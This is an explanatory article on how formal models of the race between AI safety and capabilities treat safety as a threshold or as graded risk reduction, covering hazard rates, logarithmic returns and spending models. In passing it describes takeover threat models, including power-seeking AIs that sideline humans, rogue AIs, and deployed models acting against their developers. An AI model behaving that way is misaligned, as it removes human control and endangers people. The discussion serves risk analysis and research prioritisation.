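# Binary and graded safety in models of the race between AI safety and AI capabilities

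## What does it mean to treat safety as binary or as graded?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI often describe its development as a race between progress in safety and progress in capabilities. Capabilities are the things AI systems can do, such as writing software, planning, or running experiments without supervision. Safety is the knowledge of how to build and run those systems without a catastrophe, which in this literature usually means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The outcome depends on how far each has advanced when AI first becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Companies and countries also race each other, which matters here mainly because it changes how fast safety and capabilities grow.

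Much of the safety work is alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of proposals to slow AI down, also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing as safety work. Gan treats the results as a stock of knowledge, because a method learned now can still protect later, stronger systems. This stock is usually written S.

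A mathematical model of the race has to specify what an addition to S does. In a binary model, the outcome depends only on whether alignment has been solved when dangerous AI arrives. In a graded model, each addition to S lowers the risk of catastrophe by some amount. Partial safety work may be worth nothing in the binary case, like a bridge that spans nine tenths of a river, but it helps in the graded case, like a sea wall at nine tenths of its planned height that still keeps out most storms.

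### Where the race framing came from

The idea goes back at least to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential but could influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should try to delay the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the idea to intellectual work in general, because they thought a good outcome from superhuman AI also depended on solving problems in decision theory and value theory. A history of these terms, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes their recommendation that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before arbitrary superhuman AI.

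That recommendation contains both kinds of model. "Outpace" fits a graded model because it compares two speeds, and one can exceed the other by a little or a lot, whereas "before" fits a binary model because it compares the dates of two events, and even a small delay counts as failure.

The current debate has the same ambiguity. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that capabilities may accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Keeping up sounds like a matter of degree, and neither text specifies a finishing line.

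### What "solved" can mean

A binary model does need a finishing line, and people mean quite different things by solving alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, offers one of the more careful definitions. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals:

- Safety: avoiding a loss-of-control scenario, in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.
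- Benefits: getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task.

The problem is difficult because pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. On this definition, people have solved the problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and can safely draw out those agents' main useful abilities.

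People can therefore fail to solve alignment without suffering a catastrophe. They might never build superintelligent agents at all, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem. They might build such agents but be able to use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, which counts as handling it. They might also stay safe but give up the benefits, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure".

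One developer could also solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense when it is already too late, because a rogue AI is loose elsewhere or because less cautious developers hold most of the power. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out several stricter standards, including safety that lasts forever, safety that lets a developer stay competitive with the most reckless one, and AI that fully shares the values humans would hold after ideal reflection.

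Binary models reduce all this to two numbers. The threshold, D, is the safety stock at which alignment counts as solved. The deadline, T, is the date when AI capable of causing catastrophe arrives. Alignment is solved in time if the stock at the deadline, S(T), is at least D. The height of D depends largely on what the modeller means by "solved". D is much higher if that means permanent safety than if it means only safe help from the first superintelligent systems. Two people can therefore agree about the state of the research but disagree about how much more is needed.

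### Three choices that the two words run together

"Binary" and "graded" can describe any of three separate choices in a model, and a modeller can choose differently on each. The outcome may be all-or-nothing or partly good. The probability of success may jump at a threshold or rise smoothly with the safety stock. Finally, people may face the risk once or for as long as dangerous systems exist.

Most formal models treat the outcome as binary, with a single disaster that either happens or doesn't. In Gan's model, the disaster is the irreversible loss of human control, which cannot be partial. This is a simplification, and Carlsmith notes that rogue AIs might end up controlling only some fraction of civilization. An outcome that avoids disaster but requires sacrifices also falls between triumph and disaster. Someone who cares about these intermediate outcomes can value safety work that makes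 a bad outcome less bad, even if it doesn't affect whether the outcome is bad.

A model can treat safety precautions as graded even when the outcome is all-or-nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple early example, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0.

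So the outcome for the world is binary, but its probability is graded. If the winning team raises its precautions, s, from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of disaster falls by ten percentage points, and a further rise to 0.8 lowers it by another ten. Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much competition reduces s. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Two teams then settle on s = 0.5, and five teams settle on s = 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Competition in this model raises the probability of disaster, but there is no threshold at which the world goes from safe to unsafe.

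Many models combine an all-or-nothing outcome with a probability of success that rises gradually with safety work. In these models partial safety still helps, just as a better surgeon improves a patient's odds even though the patient either survives or dies. It is therefore a mistake to argue that partial safety is no safety because extinction is all-or-nothing. For the value of safety work, a model is binary when the probability of success jumps. In the pure case, success is impossible while S(T) is below D and certain once S(T) reaches D. If D is unknown, even that jump can disappear, because the chance of success then rises with the safety stock although the threshold itself is sharp.

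### Risk taken once and risk that continues

Armstrong and colleagues treat the danger as a single chance event that occurs when the first powerful AI is created. Other modellers treat danger as accumulating while dangerous systems are running or while developers are building stronger ones, so they need a rate of risk per unit of time.

The hazard rate, usually written λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the integral of λ over the whole dangerous period, which is λ times the length of the period if the rate is constant. The chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is e^(−H), so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

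In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is a little below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in December only if none happened from January to November. The gap between H and the probability widens as H grows, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

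Gan's example is close to a current proposal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, for instance at less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would impose roughly the 11 percent risk in Gan's example.

When risk continues over time, safety can affect the hazard rate smoothly or through a threshold. In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers the hazard smoothly by multiplying it by e^(−S), so each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the remaining hazard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put a threshold into the rate itself. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed in between. (Their "safety threshold"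 represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, so it corresponds to the safety stock here.) The hazard is zero as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level of safety. Above that level, the hazard may jump to some positive value, and it can then climb as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

This model shows that the three choices can be made separately. Its outcome is all-or-nothing, its hazard can have both a jump and a slope, and its risk continues for as long as capabilities stay ahead of safety, even if both firms stop developing. Suppose the slope is flat, so that the hazard is zero below the line and 0.01 a month above it. If the firms pause and safety needs six months to catch up, the chance of catastrophe during the wait is about 5.8 percent. If extra safety work cuts the wait to three months, the chance is about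 3 percent. So even with a binary hazard, extra safety work reduces the risk by degrees, because it shortens the exposure. A threshold in the hazard rate is therefore a much weaker assumption than a threshold in the final probability of success, and people who describe AI risk as having a "threshold" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

### What one more unit and one more year are worth

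The distinction matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for another alignment team, or a government deciding whether to slow development, because both want to know how much a small addition of safety work or time would raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Write p(S) for that probability when the safety stock at the deadline is S. The marginal value of safety work is the slope of this curve, p′(S), at the stock the world is going to have. In the pure binary model with a known threshold D, the slope is zero on both sides of D, and extra safety work helps only if it moves the stock across D. In a graded model the slope is positive throughout, though it can vary with S.

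Time is valuable mainly because it adds to the stock of safety progress. Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), rests the basic case for slowing down on the premise that safety progress takes time, and adds that this holds even if AIs do most of the alignment research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence first, argues that faster development leaves less time to study the systems at each level of capability, so less safety progress can be expected by the time the next level arrives.

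If a short delay only gives the safety stock more time to grow, its value is p′(S) multiplied by the stock's growth rate. Either factor can be small. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. On that view, a twelve-month delay would improve safety far more now than it would have then. Gan is more cautious and points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

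A delay can also prolong the danger from systems that already exist, which is the part of the risk that modellers call state hazard. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observes that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, including those from synthetic biology, so postponing it prolongs exposure to them. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to raise it otherwise. The value of one more unit of safety work therefore depends on the shape of p(S) near the stock of safety work the world will actually have. The value of one more year of delay also depends on how much the year adds to that stock and on what else happens during it.

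## What is extra safety work worth if alignment must be solved by a deadline?

Suppose that nobody can move the deadline, T. People can then influence only the safety stock on that date, S(T), and research that finishes later has no value. In the pure binary model, where S(T) must reach the threshold, D, the value of a little more work depends on how much people know about D.

### A known threshold

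Suppose solving alignment takes exactly 20,000 researcher-years, and the world is on course to complete 10,000 by the deadline. If a funder pays for another 1,000, the total rises to 11,000 and the chance of success stays at zero. If the world were on course for 19,500, the same 1,000 researcher-years would raise the chance from zero to one, and if it were on course for 25,000, they would be unnecessary because the chance would already be one.

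The value of each funder's contribution then depends on what the others give. Suppose ten funders could each pay for 1,000 researcher-years on top of the first 10,000. If all ten pay, the stock reaches 20,000 and every contribution was necessary, but if one holds back, the other nine have wasted their money. A funder who knew D would therefore want a joint commitment large enough to close the whole gap, and without one would do better to spend the money on something else.

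### An unknown threshold

Nobody knows D for alignment, so the calculation has to use probabilities. If F(s) is the probability that D is at most s, then the probability of success is F(S(T)), and extra safety work of size Δ raises it by F(S(T) + Δ) − F(S(T)). When Δ is small, this increase is roughly Δ times f(S(T)), where f is the slope of F, also called the probability density of D.

An extra amount Δ of safety work changes the outcome only if the threshold D falls between S(T), the stock of safety work the world will have by the deadline, and S(T) + Δ. If D is lower, people solve the problem anyway, and if it is higher, they fail even with the extra work. The marginal value of safety work is therefore the probability density of D at S(T).

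General optimism or pessimism is therefore a poor guide to what extra work is worth. Suppose one researcher thinks the world has a 5 percent chance of solving alignment in time and another thinks it has an 80 percent chance. If both think there is a 1 percent chance that the next 1,000 researcher-years will make the difference between failure and success, they should value those years equally. A 95 percent chance of failure doesn't imply that more work is hopeless, or that it is especially urgent.

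A single best guess for D can mislead in a similar way. If D were certain to be slightly above the expected stock, a little more safety work would solve the problem. But if the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller than the guess, the extra work would add little to the chance of success, because D is very unlikely to fall within the small range that the work would cover.

*Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty*, an essay that ranks scenarios from very easy to impossible, similarly describes research as raising the chance of a good outcome by dealing with harder and harder scenarios.

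### Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns

Calculating the value of extra safety work requires choosing a shape for F. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed one in 2014, in a series of essays for the Global Priorities Project that began with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The essays concern problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but the method doesn't apply to it because people could estimate the cost fairly well.

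Cotton-Barratt assumes a sharp threshold, D, as the binary model does. Under his test, someone is uncertain enough for the method to apply if they would put at most a 30 percent probability on D lying between X and 10X, whatever the value of X. Beliefs that pass can't be concentrated in a narrow range on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten. They probably form a smooth, wide hump that is almost flat near the middle.

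He therefore replaces the hump with a box, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability between a lower bound x, where success first becomes plausible, and an upper bound y. The chance of success with z resources is then

F(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Take x as 1,000 researcher-years, y as 1,000,000 and the stock at the deadline as 10,000. The work has covered one of the three factors of ten, so the chance of success is one in three. Another 1,000 researcher-years add ln(1.1)/ln(1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Doubling the stock to 20,000 adds about 10 points. When D was known to be 20,000, the same 1,000 researcher-years added nothing. (These beliefs are slightly too confident for the 30 percent test, because each factor of ten holds a third of the probability, but Cotton-Barratt allows for looser versions of it.)

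These returns are logarithmic. Every doubling of the stock adds the same number of points, so each extra researcher-year adds less as the stock grows. At a stock of 100,000, another 1,000 researcher-years would add only 0.14 points.

The one-in-three figure describes what someone should believe before any work starts. If researchers have already put in 10,000 researcher-years and can see that they haven't succeeded, D must be above 10,000. They can cut off the left-hand third of the box and spread its probability over the rest. The next 1,000 researcher-years are then worth about 2.1 points, and the next doubling about 15. Cotton-Barratt makes this step conditional on people being able to recognise success. They may not be able to in alignment, because a method that works on every existing system might fail on a much more capable one. Researchers who can't tell whether they have succeeded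 should keep some probability on having already crossed the threshold, which puts the value of the next 1,000 researcher-years between 1.4 and 2.1 points.

### Where the logarithmic rule fails

Cotton-Barratt names several cases in which returns won't be logarithmic. A project may combine a discovery of unknown difficulty with a large and predictable amount of routine work. If the routine part takes 1,000 units, D can't be below 1,000 and may well be just above it, so the first 1,000 units can't succeed alone and the next few are unusually valuable. People may also know a slow method that is sure to work but would take 100,000 units. Their probability for D is then spread over the range up to 100,000, with extra weight on 100,000 itself. Some problems also have no solution. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution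 exists.

A later essay, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), adds the case in which nobody knows where to begin, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation. One commenter calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", an assumption to use until one knows more, and gives the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved that problem, because neither sum would pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

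The same essay offers a little evidence for the rule. Mathematicians had been proving a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their numbers grew roughly exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. But that pattern describes a large collection of separate problems. Cotton-Barratt explains that if a field has about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, each doubling of effort solves about as many as the last, so the returns are logarithmic in fact as well as in expectation. He excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment in a binary model is an extreme example of such a field, so the record of mathematics can support the wide spread of belief about D but can't make the actual payoff any smoother.

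### Putting alignment into the formula

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley (2026) had language models make rough estimates of all the work done on AI safety and alignment since 2001. The estimates ranged from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean near 10,000. For comparison, making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to and including the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than the rocketry, and guesses that researchers are 10 to 20 percent of the way to solving it.

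The field has been growing by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, the total work done would rise from 10,000 to about 25,000 by a deadline five years away. If D lies between 10,000 and 1,000,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance of success is about 20 percent, or roughly four points for each year of growth. Dearnaley wants the field to grow by 50 percent a year instead, which would bring the total to about 40,000 and the chance of success to about 30 percent.

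The answer is much bleaker if, as Dearnaley guesses, 10,000 person-years are 10 to 20 percent of the job. D is then between 50,000 and 100,000 person-years, and stocks of 25,000 and 40,000 both fall short. In a strictly binary model with a fixed deadline, the whole expansion of the field would be worth nothing unless it went further than Dearnaley proposes.

Two other details in Dearnaley's account would change the calculation. He expects a long final stretch of painstaking work, like the decades of boiler inspections that made up much of steam safety. This is Cotton-Barratt's predictable part, and it makes early success less likely than the box implies. But AI systems close to human level might contribute millions of person-years of alignment research within a few years, which would make even an Apollo-sized threshold achievable. Dearnaley doubts people could safely leave the work to such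 systems, and thinks trusted humans would still have to plan and check it.

### How fast to spend

A philanthropist also has to decide when to spend. Funding research now means it will be ready even if dangerous AI arrives early, but investing the money first can pay for more research later.

One early model of this choice uses the same threshold. A philanthropist starts with a fixed amount of capital, decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. The time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain. They follow log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), so either could easily be several times larger than expected. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies and the remaining money is worthless. If enough has been done, the philanthropist's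 benefit is the logarithm of the remaining capital.

With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. With a median only a decade away, spending is 5 percent a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI still hasn't appeared. With a median a century away, spending is zero for fifty years. An earlier deadline favors earlier spending because investments have less time to grow.

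The levels are much less reliable. The 2050 median came from surveys that are now outdated, and Dearnaley, writing in 2026, assumed five to twenty years. A model with one decision per decade is of little use for a deadline three or five years away. The low rates also depend on the value placed on leftover money. In an earlier draft, which counted only the chance of survival, spending took a far larger share of the capital each decade, and sometimes all of it.

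Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached a different answer with a more detailed model. Their model includes diminishing returns to research, spending on influence over AI developers, and the possibility of a "fire alarm" that reveals AGI's arrival date shortly beforehand. They tentatively recommended that funders together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. Both models favour spending faster when the deadline is near, but the recommended rates vary sevenfold, so they give little guidance for setting a budget.

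### How much depends on the shape of F

All of these results depend on an assumed distribution for D. In the table, the stock at the deadline is fixed at 25,000 researcher-years, and only the belief about the threshold changes.

| Belief about D, in researcher-years | Chance of success | Gain from 1,000 more | Gain from reaching 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box from 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.9 points | 10 points |
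| Log-normal with a median of about 100,000 | 9% | 0.7 points | 10 points |
| Box from 15,000 to 30,000 (steam-engine safety) | 74% | 5.7 points | 26 points |
| Box from 50,000 to 100,000 (10 to 20 percent done) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| About 3.5 million (Apollo) | 0% | 0 | 0 |

(The log-normal row puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of three or so of the median, and then rules out values below 10,000.)

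Cotton-Barratt left open what would happen if a log-normal curve replaced the box. Here the change halves the chance of success but hardly affects what extra work is worth. Where the belief is concentrated matters far more than the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result by splitting a problem's tractability into parts. The upper bound y enters only through a logarithm, so raising it from 1 million to 10 million, with 10,000 done, cuts the value of extra work by just a third. But he also includes a correction for whether success is plausible with the resources spent so far. For a project like sending people to other stars, that correction is close to zero, which brings the whole estimate close to zero.

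People who are unsure which row is right can average the gains. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance to an Apollo-sized problem and 20 percent to one like steam-engine safety should expect another 1,000 researcher-years to add about 1.1 points. That is more than the gain in the first row, even though this person is more pessimistic about success. Nearly all the value of extra work comes from the chance that the threshold is close, even for people who think it is probably far away.

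There is little evidence about how large that possibility is. Dearnaley calls the 10 to 20 percent figure a gut feeling. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. In the terms used here, Greenblatt believes f is large over the range of stocks a serious effort could reach. Others disagree, and no experiment has measured f.

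*Understanding how hard alignment is* argues that, in the short term, finding out how difficult alignment is may matter more than trying to solve it. In a binary model, such research helps by changing what people do next. If D turned out to be near 30,000, a joint push would be well worthwhile. If D turned out to be in the millions, further ordinary research would be pointless, and people should work on delaying the deadline instead.

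Difficulty also may not be a fixed quantity of work. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that luck and the type of work matter too, but expects them to make little difference. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), an economics paper about research in general, uses a model without a threshold. A problem-solver spends resources to think up approaches, some of them sound and the rest useless. Work on a sound approach produces a breakthrough at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver can't see which approaches are sound or whether the problem is easy.

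In this model, the chance of success depends on how work is divided among approaches as well as on the total amount, so a count of researcher-years is not enough to estimate it. In one of Wu's illustrations, three in four approaches are sound, the problem is as likely to be hard as easy, and a breakthrough on a sound approach takes on average half a unit of effort if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. With these values, three units of effort spent on a single approach succeed 73 percent of the time, while one unit on each of three approaches succeeds 91 percent of the time, ignoring the effort needed to think them up.

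Failure is also harder to interpret in Wu's model. In the threshold model, every year without success proves that D is larger than people had hoped. In Wu's, it may mean that the problem is hard or that the approach is bad. With the same values, one unit of unsuccessful work on a single approach raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 60 percent. After three units, the probability falls back to 53 percent, because the approach is by then almost certainly useless, and failure with a useless approach is no evidence about the problem's difficulty. Wu shows that a solver in this position should sometimes return to approaches they had set aside, which would never make sense if they knew how hard the problem was.

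Wu's solver is impatient and has no deadline, so the paper doesn't give a value for safety work. But it weakens the step that cut 10,000 researcher-years off the bottom of the box. Some people believe that alignment needs a fundamentally new idea, and that most of the work so far went into approaches that could never have succeeded. If they are right, those years are weak evidence of how much work a sound approach would take, and another 1,000 researcher-years could be worth far more on a new approach than on the existing ones.

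## What is extra safety work worth if it lowers risk by degrees?

When safety work lowers risk by degrees, the value of a little more work depends on how the danger arises. If the danger comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligent system, extra safety work is worth most when the risk is highest. But if the danger builds up over months or years, extra work can be worth almost nothing when the risk is very high.

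### A risk taken once

The simplest graded model assumes that each unit of safety work removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If r is the probability of catastrophe and r0 is what it would be with no safety work, then

r = r0 e^(−kS),

where k measures how effective the work is. A small addition to S lowers the risk by about kr times its size, so the marginal value of safety work is kr. Suppose the risk starts at 80 percent and a research programme halves it, which saves 40 percentage points. A second programme that is just as good saves 20 points, and a third saves 10.

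In this model, the more risk someone sees, the more they should value safety work, though this need not hold when there is a threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 80 percent should value the same work sixteen times as highly as someone who puts it at 5 percent, if they agree about k.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes roughly this kind of risk, with the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe declining gradually as safety work advances. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with heart disease, who might postpone a dangerous operation in the hope of a safer method. He acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, but he expects the same considerations to apply.

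### How much to spend

A constant fractional reduction implies that enough work could bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, drops that assumption by adding a floor. If people spend x on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 e^(−αx).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ0. The marginal value of spending is α times the removable risk that remains. Someone who thinks the danger is large but mostly unavoidable therefore has little reason to spend.

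People in Jones's model divide their income between consumption and safety, and face the risk once, at the end of a period of about ten years. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at about $10 million, as US agencies do when they set safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations. The best plan is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

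Spending rises with the initial risk, from 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 0.5 percent to 23.2 percent at a risk of 2 percent. It is below the baseline for both a low and a high α. If a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best plan is to spend 7.2 percent, because the money achieves little. If it would remove 80 percent, the best plan is to spend 12.5 percent, because a smaller sum removes most of the removable risk.

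Nobody knows the true values, so Jones drew them at random ten million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year for the US, in about two thirds of the draws. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

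These percentages may be too high, because Jones appears to count the protection that ten years of spending would buy but the consumption lost in only one of those years. In the baseline case, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of protection. If the cost is counted for all ten years, it buys about thirty cents' worth, and the best plan is to spend nothing.

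Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher. With the cost counted for all ten years, a risk of 5 percent justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and 10 percent justifies 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so people who accept those estimates can still accept the conclusion. People who think the risk is 1 percent would have to place some value on future generations to reach it, or believe that safety spending works much better than Jones assumes.

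### Danger that accumulates

When danger builds up over a period, safety work acts on the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of survival is e^(−H). If each unit of work removes a constant fraction of the hazard, then

H = H0 e^(−S),

where H0 is the cumulative hazard with no safety work. A small addition to S raises the chance of survival by H e^(−H) times its size. This marginal value is small when H is close to zero, because there is little danger left to remove. It is also small when H is large, because e^(−H) shrinks much faster than H grows. It peaks at H = 1, where the chance of survival is about 37 percent.

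The table shows the effect of raising S by 0.1, which removes 9.5 percent of the hazard. The last column gives the gain if the same work removed 9.5 percent of a one-time risk.

| Cumulative hazard, H | Risk of catastrophe | Gain if danger accumulates | Gain if the risk is taken once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 1.386 | 75% | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 63% | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |
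| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

At low risk the two models give nearly the same results, because the probability of catastrophe is then almost equal to H. Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent is well within this range, so replacing the single event with an accumulating danger would hardly change the results. At a risk of 99 percent, the gains from a little safety work differ by a factor of more than twenty. Bostrom's expectation that a single launch can stand in for a gradual process is therefore reasonable for people who think the risk is low. For people who think catastrophe is nearly certain, the single-launch model badly overstates what a little safety work can do.

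If humanity could recover from every catastrophe and carry on, H would be the average number of catastrophes during the period. The gain almost disappears at H = 5 because safety work that prevents one catastrophe in ten will rarely save a world that was going to have four or five, when in reality a single one is enough to end it. A small amount of extra work saves the world almost only when exactly one catastrophe was coming. The probability of exactly one is H e^(−H), the marginal value from before. It is about 3 percent at H = 5, 37 percent at H = 1, and 9 percent at H = 0.1.

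So someone can believe that every bit of safety work lowers the danger and still expect the next bit to achieve very little. Larger efforts look better. If the hazard starts at H = 5, halving it once raises the chance of survival from 0.7 percent to 8 percent, and further halvings raise it to 29, 54 and 73 percent. The third halving adds about 25 points, over three times as much as the first, but it can only happen after the first two.

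Knowing the overall risk isn't enough to work out what extra safety work is worth either. Suppose one person is sure that H is about 0.79, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 5 or 0.1. Both put the risk at about 54 percent. Adding 0.1 to S lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points by the first person's beliefs but only 0.6 by the second's, because the second expects the world to be either nearly safe already or so dangerous that the extra work would barely help. If the risk were taken once, the two would value the work equally.

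The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion by a separate argument. As Harris summarises it, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because surviving this century secures less of a future if later centuries are just as dangerous. Thorstad's argument is about the value of survival, whereas H e^(−H) describes how much a given piece of work raises the chance of survival.

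### State hazard and step hazard

To apply the accumulating model to AI, a modeller has to say where the hazard comes from. In simplified notation, Gan writes the hazard rate as

λ = (h + g × v) e^(−S).

The term h is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of the current capability in the world. A deployed model has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. The term g is the step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained, which arises because developers are training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying g by v, the speed of progress, gives a danger per month. Going slower therefore prolongs exposure to the state hazard but leaves the total step hazard of reaching a given capability unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

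Gan applies this to the period between two AI Futures Project milestones, an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. State and step hazard contribute equally, and both rise steeply with capability, so three quarters of the total danger falls in roughly the last three months. Ordinary safety research produces knowledge along the way, but the hazard rate still climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. If the final rate lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70 percent.

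The total is H = 1.386, or a 75 percent risk. Ordinary safety research already keeps the risk much lower than it would otherwise be. If that research produced only half as much knowledge, the risk at full speed would be 93.5 percent.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calculated this number, without experimental evidence, from the AI Futures Project's guesses that the risk would be 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors capped each company's risk.

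The calculation treats the second case as a twelve-month pause at the start of the period, with safety research continuing at its usual rate. A 40 percent risk corresponds to H = 0.511. The year of waiting adds only 0.018 to H, because the first model is not very dangerous, so the knowledge gained during that year has to cut the other 1.386 to 0.493. That leaves 36 percent of the original hazard after twelve months, a fall of 8.3 percent a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries, uses the same figure.

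The AI Futures Project offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how difficult alignment is. The same calculation would give about 3.6 percent a month if the project had guessed 60 percent for the capped case, and about 14.5 percent if it had guessed 20 percent.

The fit also attributes the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent to research, though the AI Futures Project expected part of it to come from other sources. Under the project's risk cap, companies would have reasons to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their systems more closely, and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. Those precautions can lower risk without adding much knowledge. If they account for a large part of the fall, the true yield of research is lower than 8.3 percent.

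### What more safety research would buy

Computing power for safety research has diminishing returns in Gan's model. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Compared with a 5 percent share, a 20 percent share makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and a 100 percent share makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

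In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates what a company could gain by moving computing power from its customers to safety research, especially in the early months, while keeping capabilities on their original schedule. Customers would receive 11.5 percent less service over the period. A starting risk of 75 percent would fall to 51 percent, and a starting risk of 25 percent would fall to 14 percent.

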